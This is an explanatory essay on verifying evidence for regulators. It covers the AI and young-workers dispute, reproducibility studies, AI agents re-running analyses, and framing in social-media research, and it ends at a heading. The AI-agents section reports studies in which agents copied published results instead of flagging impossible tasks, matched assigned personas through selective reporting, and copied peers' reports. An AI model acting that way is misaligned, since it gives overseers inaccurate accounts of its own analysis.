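In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet raised an objection that requires only arithmetic. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year but dismiss nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look as if it targeted young workers.

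Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but a reader can confirm this calculation without trusting them. The calculation shows that a fall limited to young workers is weak evidence that AI caused it. It doesn't explain why hiring would fall more in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

Their timing objection took almost as little work. Nearly half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, only months after ChatGPT's launch and before OpenAI released the business version that August. It seems unlikely that companies had reorganised so much work by then. Iscenko and Curto Millet also examined 238 million job advertisements and found that openings in the most exposed occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the launch. They used an existing database, but a critic without access to it could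 not have made this part of the argument.

The Stanford economists conceded some of this. In their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that when they compared workers within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024. Other causes were probably at least partly responsible for the earlier falls. The objection took little work to make, and it changed the claim about when any AI effect began, but it did not eliminate the later decline.

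The two sides also reached different conclusions from placebo tests covering early 2020, when generative AI could not have caused job losses. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements still fell more sharply in exposed occupations, which suggests that such jobs are generally more vulnerable to economic shocks. But in their November paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before generative AI, including during the pandemic. Both findings can be correct, because advertisements and employment are different outcomes, but a checker who ran only one of these tests would have been overconfident.

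**Interest rates**

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, just as advertisements for exposed jobs started to fall. The coincidence is easy to notice, but to estimate how much of the employment gap the rate increases explain, an economist needs to know how sensitive each kind of job is to interest rates. Three attempts gave different answers.

- Brynjolfsson and colleagues used existing estimates of this sensitivity and found that AI-exposed occupations were on average less sensitive than others. They acknowledged that these estimates were coarse and not specific to young workers.
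- Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US Census Bureau tabulations of employer records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries within each state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Unexpected changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.
- Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch, but this disappeared once their model allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

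These estimates conflict less than they appear to because they cover different people. Frank and colleagues studied workers of all ages in 22 broad occupational groups. Many new graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance, so an effect limited to first jobs could be missing from the unemployment records. To cover graduates, they also analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. That gap also opened before ChatGPT's launch.

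Later data provided some evidence that re-analyzing the early data could not. Interest rates peaked, but the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue, this makes interest rates a less convincing explanation for the recent part of the decline. Other causes that also persisted remain possible.

**Remote work**

Remote work is one of those causes. Beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so employers who let staff work from home may prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do at home are also largely the ones AI can affect. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between a job's exposure to remote work and its exposure to AI.

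Lambert and Schindler tested both explanations with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they modeled exposure to remote work and exposure to AI separately, a large increase in either (two standard deviations) predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about five percentage points lower by 2025. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

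A correlation this high makes the two causes hard to separate, because relatively few occupations score high on one measure and low on the other. Lambert and Schindler tried alternative measures and simulated measurement errors, and concluded that the errors in measuring AI exposure would have to be implausibly large to reverse the result. They also found less junior hiring where employers had advertised remote work, so their evidence was not limited to scores for what work could be done at home.

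Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless report that their gap persists after they control for remote work. They measured how many young people had jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

**Actual use of AI**

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it, so a more direct test compares employers that have adopted AI with those that have not. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes two such studies with conflicting results. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers as in the United States, but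 the decline was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged AI use.

The Danish result counts against the AI explanation, because the same pattern appeared where employers were not encouraging AI use. But AI could still be the cause, since employees may use it without encouragement, and a firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them later. The American comparison also has a selection problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI.

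Findings on recent graduates also conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, found that initial employment fell by about five percentage points and initial earnings by 13% in the most exposed tenth of college majors, relative to less exposed majors.

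Both could be right. If a tenth of graduates studied those subjects, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only half a point, which a national household survey could easily miss.

**How much checking the dispute required**

By August 2026 the Stanford economists were calling their findings descriptive patterns, "not causal estimates". They also listed evidence against their own explanation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Their within-firm estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of model. They still thought AI might be playing a meaningful part.

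Tedeschi (2026) continued the argument in November with *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, an analysis of public survey data for Stripe Economics. He found that remote work was strongly associated with weaker employment among young graduates, and that AI was less strongly associated with it. He also pointed out that employment had fallen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs.

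Critics could show that AI might not be the main cause using little more than arithmetic, product launch dates and the Federal Reserve's timetable. Even the evidence on remote work begins with a simple chart, and Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of new hires started falling in early 2022 in all four countries. But to estimate how much of the decline each cause explains, economists had to assemble employer records, job advertisements, unemployment claims and surveys of AI use. They also had to choose a new comparison to stand in for what would have happened without AI, and each choice relied on an identification assumption that someone else then had to check.

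## What happens when independent teams re-analyse the same data?

The economists arguing about AI and young workers used different datasets, which may explain part of their disagreement. In other studies, researchers removed that source of disagreement by giving several people the same data and comparing their answers. How often the answers match depends on how much of the analysis each person has to redo.

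### Running the original analysis again

Reproducing a result is the least demanding kind of re-analysis. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE study by Miske and colleagues, covered 143 papers published from 2009 to 2018. About 54% of them reproduced precisely and about 74% reproduced at least approximately, which for most figures meant within 15% of the published value.

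The teams in Brodeur's study did better, reproducing more than 85% of the published claims in 110 economics and political science articles from 2022 and 2023.

The two groups of papers differed in how much data and code their authors had shared. All 12 journals in Brodeur's study required authors to publish both, and most had an editor to enforce the rule. The SCORE papers were older and came from 62 journals with varying rules. According to the Center for Open Science, the SCORE teams precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, and 11% when they had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. Brodeur describes the 85% as a possible upper bound, since data and code are less reliably available in most of social science.

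Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI-assisted system to rerun a sample of 384 studies from three leading political science journals. About 30% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency requirements, and about 80% were afterwards. Of the 251 papers with accessible materials, 237 reproduced fully. Nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data rather than bad code.

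An agency that oversees AI companies can prevent most failures of this kind by refusing any analysis that arrives without its data and code. The check is then usually quick. Miske and colleagues report that for 63% of the SCORE papers that came with both, the teams needed little effort beyond running the code.

### Letting other analysts choose the method

Aczel and colleagues gave their analysts more freedom. At least five analysts worked on each of the 100 studies. They received one claim from the study, along with the original data and paper. Each analyst tested the claim in whatever way seemed best and reported one main result. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses. To compare the results, the researchers converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations.

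| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original effect | 34% |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original effect | 57% |
| Re-analyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Re-analyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Re-analyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims on which every re-analyst agreed with the original | 34% |

Analysts rarely contradicted the original study outright. When they disagreed with it, they had usually failed to find its effect. All five re-analyses agreed with the original for only 34% of the claims. If each re-analysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, that figure would be 22%, so the higher actual figure suggests that disagreement was concentrated in the weaker claims. A majority vote would have upheld 80 of the 100 claims.

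These differences are large compared with a diffuse harm. Two-thirds of the re-analysts' estimates differed from the original result by more than 0.05 standard deviations, which is the companion app's average effect. Most of the published effects were much bigger, with a median of 0.43, so a change of method might move the companion-app estimate by less. But a shift of 0.05 would double the estimated harm or reduce it to zero. Collecting more data would not obviously help, because Aczel and colleagues found that studies with large samples were no more robust than those with small samples. An agency could survey the 12,500 people needed to detect the effect and still get different answers from different statisticians.

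The type of study mattered more. All re-analysts upheld the original conclusion in nearly half of the experimental studies but in fewer than a third of the observational ones, where researchers recorded what people did without assigning them to groups. Observational data require more decisions from the analyst, such as which background differences to adjust for. Because researchers often can't run a suitable experiment on a diffuse harm, much of the evidence will come from observational studies, whose conclusions held up less often.

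Choosing better analysts may not solve the problem. Aczel and colleagues found no difference between analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher and those who rated it lower, although few rated it low. The analyses that peer evaluators considered best also did not agree with the original more often.

Brodeur's study appears to conflict with this, because teams with more coding experience found results to be less robust. But those teams could try any number of alternative analyses and look for errors in the code, whereas Aczel's analysts each reported a single preferred result. Experience may help people find weaknesses in an analysis more than it helps them agree on the best analysis.

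Brodeur's teams also tested which changes affected the results most. Overall, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction when the teams changed the analysis. The figure was 78% when they measured the suspected cause differently, but only 45% when they measured the outcome differently, for example by dividing a continuous scale into categories. For the companion app, a similar change would be to count the people above some threshold of loneliness instead of averaging everybody's score.

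Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose data they could not get or whose original results they could not reproduce, which probably makes the literature look more reliable in their figures than it is. Other limitations could bias the figures in either direction. The analysts had read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method, but scientists also have an incentive to say something new. Some disagreements may come from the re-analysts' own mistakes, though the peer evaluations didn't suggest that bad statistics explained the variation. Five analysts are also too few to show the full range of reasonable answers to a question.

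### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a study with many more analysts. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data to test one well-known hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Such an effect would be diffuse, like the companion app's, because it would shift opinion slightly across a whole country and nobody could identify it in themselves.

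The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates. Over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter showed immigration reducing support, and about a sixth showed it increasing support. More teams rejected the hypothesis than supported it, and a few said the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of these differences by recording every decision they could identify in each team's work, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. These decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. A checker could therefore have listed every visible difference between two of the reports without learning why their estimates differed.

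One possible cause of the differing results is the researchers' prior beliefs. Breznau and colleagues surveyed the participants beforehand and reported that expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results. But in a later analysis of the same experiment, George Borjas and Breznau found that teams who favoured immigration tended to estimate that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, while teams who opposed it tended to estimate more negative ones. Teams with strong views also used different methods from the others, and Borjas and Breznau concluded that opinions affected the estimates through those choices.

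The two findings are compatible. Opinions can make one group's average estimate differ from another's and still account for little of the total scatter, just as men are taller than women on average although height varies widely within each sex. The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, so another difference between the groups, such as their training, might explain the gap. A further difficulty is that analyses of the same data have produced two different answers about whether beliefs matter.

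Even a modest effect of analysts' leanings on their results matters to an overseer if it affects who does the work. A company that wants a reassuring study can hire a team whose habits and expectations already favour that result, without asking anyone to cheat. A neutral expert might accept every decision in the team's report.

### Why disagreement does not identify the mistake

Two teams can get different results from the same data without either making an error. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) provides a clear example. Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for one US stock-market fund and had them estimate, among other things, how fast trading volume was changing. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year.

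Almost all of that spread came from whether agents measured trading volume in shares or in dollars. Among agents who made the same choice, the middle half of the answers spanned no more than 0.25 points. If a fund's price rises, the dollar value of trading can grow while the number of shares traded stays the same, so both groups could be right about what they measured. A reader still has to decide which measure the question was about.

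Other disagreements were harder to explain. When the agents estimated changes in market efficiency, the most influential decision accounted for only 17% of the variation in their estimates.

Even if one team did make a mistake, a second analysis doesn't show which one. Suppose that each of two teams has a 10% chance of making a serious error, that teams without errors always agree, and that a team with an error agrees with nobody. The chance that at least one of them has erred is 19%. If they disagree, the probability that the original team is wrong rises from 10% to 53% (0.10 divided by 0.19), but the probability that the new team is wrong is also 53%. This gives an official good reason to doubt the original study, but no reason to prefer the new one. With diffuse harms, careful teams often disagree without any errors, so disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than in this example.

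Reading two conflicting reports closely may not settle the disagreement. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents with different assigned personas analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs, yet 78% of the reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts, and 86% passed an AI review. Miao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often selective reporting from many defensible analyses, which a reviewer cannot detect from the final report alone.

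Getting the analysts to agree is not enough either. Gao and Xiao had other AI agents review each report and then let the agents that wrote the reports revise them, which barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the writing agents the five highest-rated reports brought the estimates much closer together, but mostly because the agents copied what they saw. A regulator who looked only at the final round would have mistaken this copying for independent confirmation.

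To find out why two analyses differ, a checker can replace one decision in the first with the corresponding decision from the second and see whether the results then agree. One such swap would have been enough for the trading-volume question. In the immigration experiment, the recorded decisions explained so little of the disagreement that a checker could have swapped every one without finding the cause.

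### What AI agents can redo

Until recently, this kind of research required large groups of volunteers. Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on one in which 164 teams of finance researchers did roughly 27 person-years of work. Their 150 AI agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or about $10 each.

AI agents have now attempted every level of re-analysis, from running the original code to choosing a new method. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to recreate 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data, paper and main claim from each of 180 SCORE studies and let them choose their own analysis.

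| Study | What the agent had to do | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Run the original code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% of results and 78.0% of whole papers correct |
| Xu and Yang | Run the original code | Claude | 94.4% of papers with accessible materials fully reproduced |
| Kohler and colleagues | Write new code from the methods description | GPT-5.4 | 91% of coefficients in the right direction |
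| Liu and colleagues | Write new code from the paper | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.4% of 2,190 claims reproduced |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Choose and carry out an analysis | Claude Opus 4.7 | Same conclusion as the original in 80% of studies |

Agents have improved quickly. In 2024, the best agent got 19% of the hardest tasks right on a similar reproduction test. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the models in the table with newer ones, so current agents would probably do better than those shown.

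Some of the remaining failures come from the data or the original papers rather than the agents. Liu and colleagues attributed 60% of their failures to problems with data, mainly records that were no longer available, and only 11% to mistakes by the agent. Kohler and colleagues found that incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers were the largest source of errors. A better model can only make better guesses about the missing details.

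The 91% in Kohler's study is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that always guessed "positive" would have been right about the direction 68% of the time. When Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents repeat the papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs, although the overall quality of most tables changed little.

Holtdirk and colleagues compared their agents with Aczel's human analysts on 82 studies that both had re-analysed. The agents reached the original conclusion in 95% of these studies and the humans in 83%. The agents' estimates came within 0.05 of the original effect in 40% of the studies, compared with 28% for the humans.

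Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have kept closer to the original paper, so their results do not show that they were better analysts. Across studies, the agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human re-analysts' estimates. Removing the methods section, or giving the agents only the abstract, made little difference, but an abstract usually states the result, so the agents could still have followed it. If agents do tend to repeat published results, they are of little use to an agency that wants a second opinion.

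Alizadeh and colleagues found a more blatant example. Claude Code recognised all ten impossible tasks in their test when it didn't have the published paper, but only 63% of the time when it was given the paper, and otherwise it tended to copy the published number. An overseer can avoid this by hiding the original results from the agent, as Kohler and colleagues did.

Adding AI to a human team doesn't always improve the check. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models reproduced 37% of results on their own. Human teams that used the models did not measurably outperform teams without them, and they detected fewer major errors. Today's coding agents are far better at running an analysis, but people who expect them to catch mistakes may still check less carefully.

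### Does cheap rebuilding make the gap matter less?

An agency that can redo an analysis for a few dollars may not need a cheaper way to check it. Holtdirk and colleagues ran each study five times with a limit of $5 per run, so a study cost at most $25. At that rate, the agency that could check only 20 of 500 submissions by hand could have agents re-analyse all 500 for at most $12,500. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) also points out that researchers seldom repeat each other's work because everyone gains from the check while the person who does it bears the burden, which automation reduces.

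Agents can also explore far more alternatives than a human team would. After their experiment with trading data, Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the reasonable choices behind a published result, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten published studies, and each took hours of computing and cost tens of dollars. Most results kept their direction, but many lost their statistical significance. In two papers, no valid combination produced a significant result in the published direction. Five papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

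These findings depend on an AI agent's judgement of which choices were valid. In three of the ten papers, the agent rejected the authors' own main choice. Specialists might defend some of those choices, but outsiders cannot easily dispute the agent's judgement because Gao and Xiao kept the papers anonymous to protect their authors.

Liu and colleagues had agents try alternative methods on 579 findings that the agents had fully reproduced. The agents flagged 55 (9.5%) because a different choice seemed to change a major conclusion. The computing was cheap, but checking the flags took expensive expert time. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases. In nine, they decided that the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative would make an important difference, and the tenth needed further study. Ten cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate of false alarms, but an agency that acted on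 every flag would probably have rejected many sound analyses.

Easier analysis also helps the producer. A company can have agents try 1,000 ways of estimating the companion app's effect and publish the one that looks best. The agency's single re-analysis would then be one more estimate among many, with no particular reason to trust it over the others.

The agency can respond by looking at the whole range of answers. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents repeatedly sample plausible analyses and record all of them. They use the results to calculate an "m-value", which Liu and colleagues describe as an estimate of how often defensible analyses produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Suppose a company reports that its app has no effect on loneliness, and only 20 of 1,000 sampled analyses give an estimate that low. The agency still doesn't know the true effect, but it knows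 the company's answer is unusual and can demand an explanation. No agency could have afforded this check a few years ago, and it doesn't require anyone to find the decision that produced the result.

A range of estimates is only as good as the set of analyses behind it. Gao and Xiao found that their agents tried fewer approaches than human teams had, and that different models consistently chose particular measures. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two agents with human teams on seven measures of support for social policy. The agents' estimates differed most consistently from the human teams' on a scale that combined several survey items. The human teams had used theory to build this scale in varied ways, while the agents seemed to use a more uniform set of items. A result could therefore look typical among the agents' analyses but unusual among those that human experts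 would consider.

Every analysis in the range also uses the same data. At Holtdirk's price, an agency could commission 1,000 re-analyses of the companion-app survey for at most $5,000. If the people the app hurt most had deleted it before the second survey, none of the 1,000 would include their answers to that survey.

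## Can a checker detect what the framing left out?

The companion-app survey team asked how much lonelier the app made its users, and any re-analysis of the survey would use the same question and data. If the app mainly harmed users' sleep, or made their families lonelier, no statistical method applied to the users' loneliness scores would reveal it.

### One set of results, several headlines

The company could say that its app barely changes the average user's loneliness, citing the rise of 0.05 standard deviations. A campaign group could say that the app made 2 million people lonelier, citing the rise of 0.25 standard deviations. Both claims are accurate, and a checker who recalculated the figure behind either claim would approve that claim.

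The two headlines describe different populations. With a few more invented numbers, the other framing choices can change the message just as much:

| Choice | Reassuring version | Worrying version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All users: loneliness rose by 0.05 | The most affected fifth: it rose by 0.25 |
| Outcome | The average of loneliness and four things the app did not change: 0.01 worse | Loneliness alone: 0.05 worse |
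| Comparison | Using social media instead, which raises loneliness by 0.04: a difference of 0.01 | Using neither: a difference of 0.05 |
| Period | The first six weeks: a rise of 0.01 | The first year: a rise of 0.05 |
| Burden of proof | Nobody has proved that the app is harmful | Nobody has proved that the app is safe |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a smaller study compares 1,570 users with 1,570 non-users and estimates a rise of 0.05, with a margin of error of 0.07. The true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.12. An official would clear the app if the standard were proof of harm, but not if it were proof of safety.

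A checker can sometimes undo a framing choice using the data the team already has. If the survey file contains each person's age, hours of use and separate answers, splitting an average by group or by outcome takes minutes, although the checker has to know which split to try. Changing the comparison or the period usually requires data that the team never collected, and an official cannot use data to determine where to put the burden of proof.

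### The figure of 0.4%

The long dispute over social media and adolescents' mental health has depended on choices like these. In many Western countries, adolescents became more depressed and anxious during the 2010s, while smartphones and social media spread. Some researchers think social media was a major cause. Sceptics often cite a 2019 study by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, which Orben describes in *Improving Transparency*.

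The study addressed a weakness in earlier research. Large surveys contain so many questions that a researcher can nearly always find a combination that shows harm, or one that doesn't. Orben therefore used specification curve analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible analysis of the data and reports all the results. The data came from three surveys of a total of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain.

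In the British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, Orben could measure well-being with any combination of the 24 questions adolescents answered or of the 25 their carers answered. There were six ways to measure technology use, and each analysis could adjust for family background or not. That makes (2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 6 × 2, or 603,979,752, possible analyses, of which Orben ran 20,004. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben considered probably too small to justify a policy change.

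The study's results still depended on a decision about what counted as technology use, even though it did not pick one convenient analysis. The psychologist Jean Twenge argues in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that the study obscured the results for social media by also counting watching television, talking on the phone and simply owning a computer.

A checker can test this objection by reading one row of Orben's published results. In the British data, the median analysis across all technology measures explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being, while the median analysis of social media alone explained 0.9%. In the larger of the two American surveys, well-being's association with social media was six times as strong as its association with technology in general, though still weak.

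The same table also supports the sceptics, because the median analysis of the British data that adjusted for background explained only 0.1%. Adjusting for background is correct if unhappy homes make adolescents both sadder and more likely to be online. But Orben's adjustments included closeness to parents and dislike of school. If social media makes adolescents withdraw from their parents or dislike school, adjusting for these things hides part of the harm. A checker can't tell from the table which explanation is true.

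Measuring an effect by the share of variation it explains is another framing choice. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) cite a different analysis of the same British survey, in which 14-year-olds who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour.

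"Twice the risk" and "less than 1% of the variation" can describe the same people. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, 200 of whom use social media heavily. Of the heavy users, 20 are depressed (10%), compared with 40 of the other 800 (5%). Heavy users have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only about 0.7% of the variation in who has depression, because most teenagers in both groups are not depressed. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 10 of the 60 cases, or one in six.

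The University of Oxford's press release, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019), made the figure more confusing by leaving the words "the variation in" out of its headline. Variation here means differences in wellbeing between adolescents. If social media had made all of them equally sadder, including those who never used it, it would have explained none of the variation.

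### Is the product safe, and did it cause the trend?

In the 2026 World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch of New York University separate two questions that participants in the debate often confuse. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of social media is reasonably safe for adolescents today. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed. They consider the safety question easier because researchers can still survey and run experiments on today's users but can't rerun the 2010s.

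Their best evidence on safety comes from experiments that asked people to cut down on social media. A meta-analysis combining 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants, found that doing so lowered depression by about 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Meta, which owns Facebook and had no incentive to find that it harms users, ran its own experiment in 2020. According to the company's summary, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely.

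Haidt and Rausch argue that studies finding no harm often combine results that researchers should analyze separately. One meta-analysis of 226 studies found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Another meta-analysis, of 27 experiments, found that reducing social media use had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When other researchers separated the experiments by length, mental health had worsened by 0.175 in those shorter than a week and improved by 0.156 in the longer ones. People who quit for a day or two may mostly experience withdrawal.

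Looking at outcomes separately can also mislead. If social media is associated with more anxiety but hardly any change in overall well-being, it is probably also associated with something good that offsets the anxiety. Haidt and Rausch cite a survey in which 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 25% of girls said it harmed their mental health. They set the benefits aside because a product, such as alcohol, can be unsafe for many people even if most enjoy it. This is a reasonable definition of safety, but a parliament considering a ban would also want to know what teenagers would lose.

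The benefits left out of the safety question also affect which standard of proof is appropriate. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the civil-trial standard, under which harm need only be more likely than not. They argue that wrongly calling social media unsafe would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until about 16, while wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. If they are right about both errors, even weaker evidence could justify action. But if some isolated teenagers depend on friends they can only reach online, waiting does more harm and the standard should be higher.

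Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that their evidence on the historical question doesn't prove that social media was a major cause, but they consider it highly plausible that it was. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harming a young user, Haidt and Rausch wrote a shorter version for Haidt's website, After Babel. The second question in that version, *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), is whether the platforms are harming entire populations, and the answer is "very likely" yes. That could be true even if something else caused most of the rise in depression after 2012. Someone who read only the shorter version could easily think it answered the historical question.

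### Similar evidence, different burdens of proof

The next chapter of the World Happiness Report, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, is more sceptical. In it, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared how three American bodies had reviewed the research on social media and adolescents between May 2023 and December 2024.

| Body | Conclusion | Advice |
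|---|---|---|
| US Surgeon General's office | There is not enough evidence that social media is sufficiently safe | Limit children's access further |
| National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine | Research does not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level | Be cautious about restrictions on everyone |
| American Psychological Association | Social media is not inherently beneficial or harmful | Change how platforms work and have parents monitor use |

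The Surgeon General's office and the National Academies could both be right, because the research may be too weak to prove either safety or harm. Much of their disagreement is about what to do in that case. A checker could confirm every study that either body cited and still not know which advice to follow.

The three bodies relied on similar kinds of research but rarely on the same articles. Together they cited 617 journal articles, of which only 24 appeared in more than one body's publications and only four in all three. The National Academies' report ran to 287 pages and cited 527 articles, so it had room for everything in the two shorter reviews. A policymaker who read only one of these reviews would not have learned about most of the research behind the others.

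Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also make the best case for caution. They looked closely at the 355 articles that were mainly about social media. Only about 17% used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect, and 82% did not distinguish between platforms. Adolescents are poor at estimating their own screen time. Time online also displaces sleep and time with friends, so even a real effect might come from what the adolescent gave up. Meanwhile, people became more aware of mental illness and doctors diagnosed it more often. A strict age limit could cut some teenagers off from help without removing whatever is harming the others.

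Their review of the citations shows which omissions a checker can find easily. The psychological association claimed that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, but the study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers and did not examine social media. Anyone who opened that study would notice. The Surgeon General's office warned that online content can normalise self-harm, but did not mention that the research it cited also found that users were commonly supportive. A checker has to read the cited article properly to catch that. If a review leaves out a relevant study altogether, a checker can't find it from the list of references.

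Przybylski co-wrote the 2019 study, and he and Lloyd-Hurwitz gave the highest marks to the most sceptical of the three bodies. One researcher also did most of the coding behind those marks. The marks may well be fair, but it would be useful if someone on the other side of the debate repeated the assessment.

### Why quitting for three weeks answers a different question

Most trials find that quitting social media has small benefits. Sceptics often argue that the benefits would be large if social media had caused the decline in adolescents' mental health. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), Chris Felton explains why he thinks the trials and the historical claim are about different things. In a typical trial, someone who has probably used social media for years gives it up for one to three weeks while nearly all their friends continue. The historical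 claim is about what happened when almost a whole generation joined and stayed for years.

These differences could matter a great deal. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks. Her friends can still show her posts, make her anxious, or use a group chat she can no longer see to arrange to meet. Felton compares her to the only person to quit smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

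Write Y(own use, friends' use) for a teenager's level of distress. The trial and the historical claim concern different subtractions:

Effect in the trial = Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, yes)

Effect on the population = Y(yes, yes) − Y(no, no)

Suppose a person's own social media use raises her distress by 0.10 standard deviations, her friends' use raises it by 0.20, and being the only one offline would raise it by 0.05. If she quits alone in a trial, she avoids the 0.10 but adds the 0.05 from being the only one offline, so the trial finds an improvement of 0.05. If everyone had stayed off social media, her distress would have been 0.30 lower, so even a perfectly conducted trial would miss five-sixths of the effect.

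There is some evidence for such a trap. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would quit too, students were on average willing to pay for it to happen. An earlier After Babel essay argues that a girl who quits Instagram by herself may suffer for it even if every girl would benefit from a mass departure.

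Felton's argument removes a reason to think the population effect was small, but it doesn't show that the effect was large. The benefits of quitting might fade after a few months, and widespread use may have pushed companies to remove some harmful content. The argument also weakens one of Haidt and Rausch's own calculations. They use an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations from the short trials to estimate that if young adults cut down for two weeks, about a third fewer would be clinically depressed. Their arithmetic is right, since a shift of that size on their well-being scale reduces the share of people below the cut-off for probable depression from about 7.7% to 5.0%. But the calculation assumes that trials of individuals can predict what would happen if everyone cut down.

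Researchers have begun to collect evidence on whole groups. Felton mentions a recent trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that suggests larger effects per person when groups deactivate their accounts together, though only about a third of the other group members complied. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived. These studies cover whole communities, but fast internet brought much more than social media. One American study of an earlier period found that well-being improved instead, which its authors attributed mainly to a stronger local economy.

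### A slanted verdict is easier to catch than a slanted question

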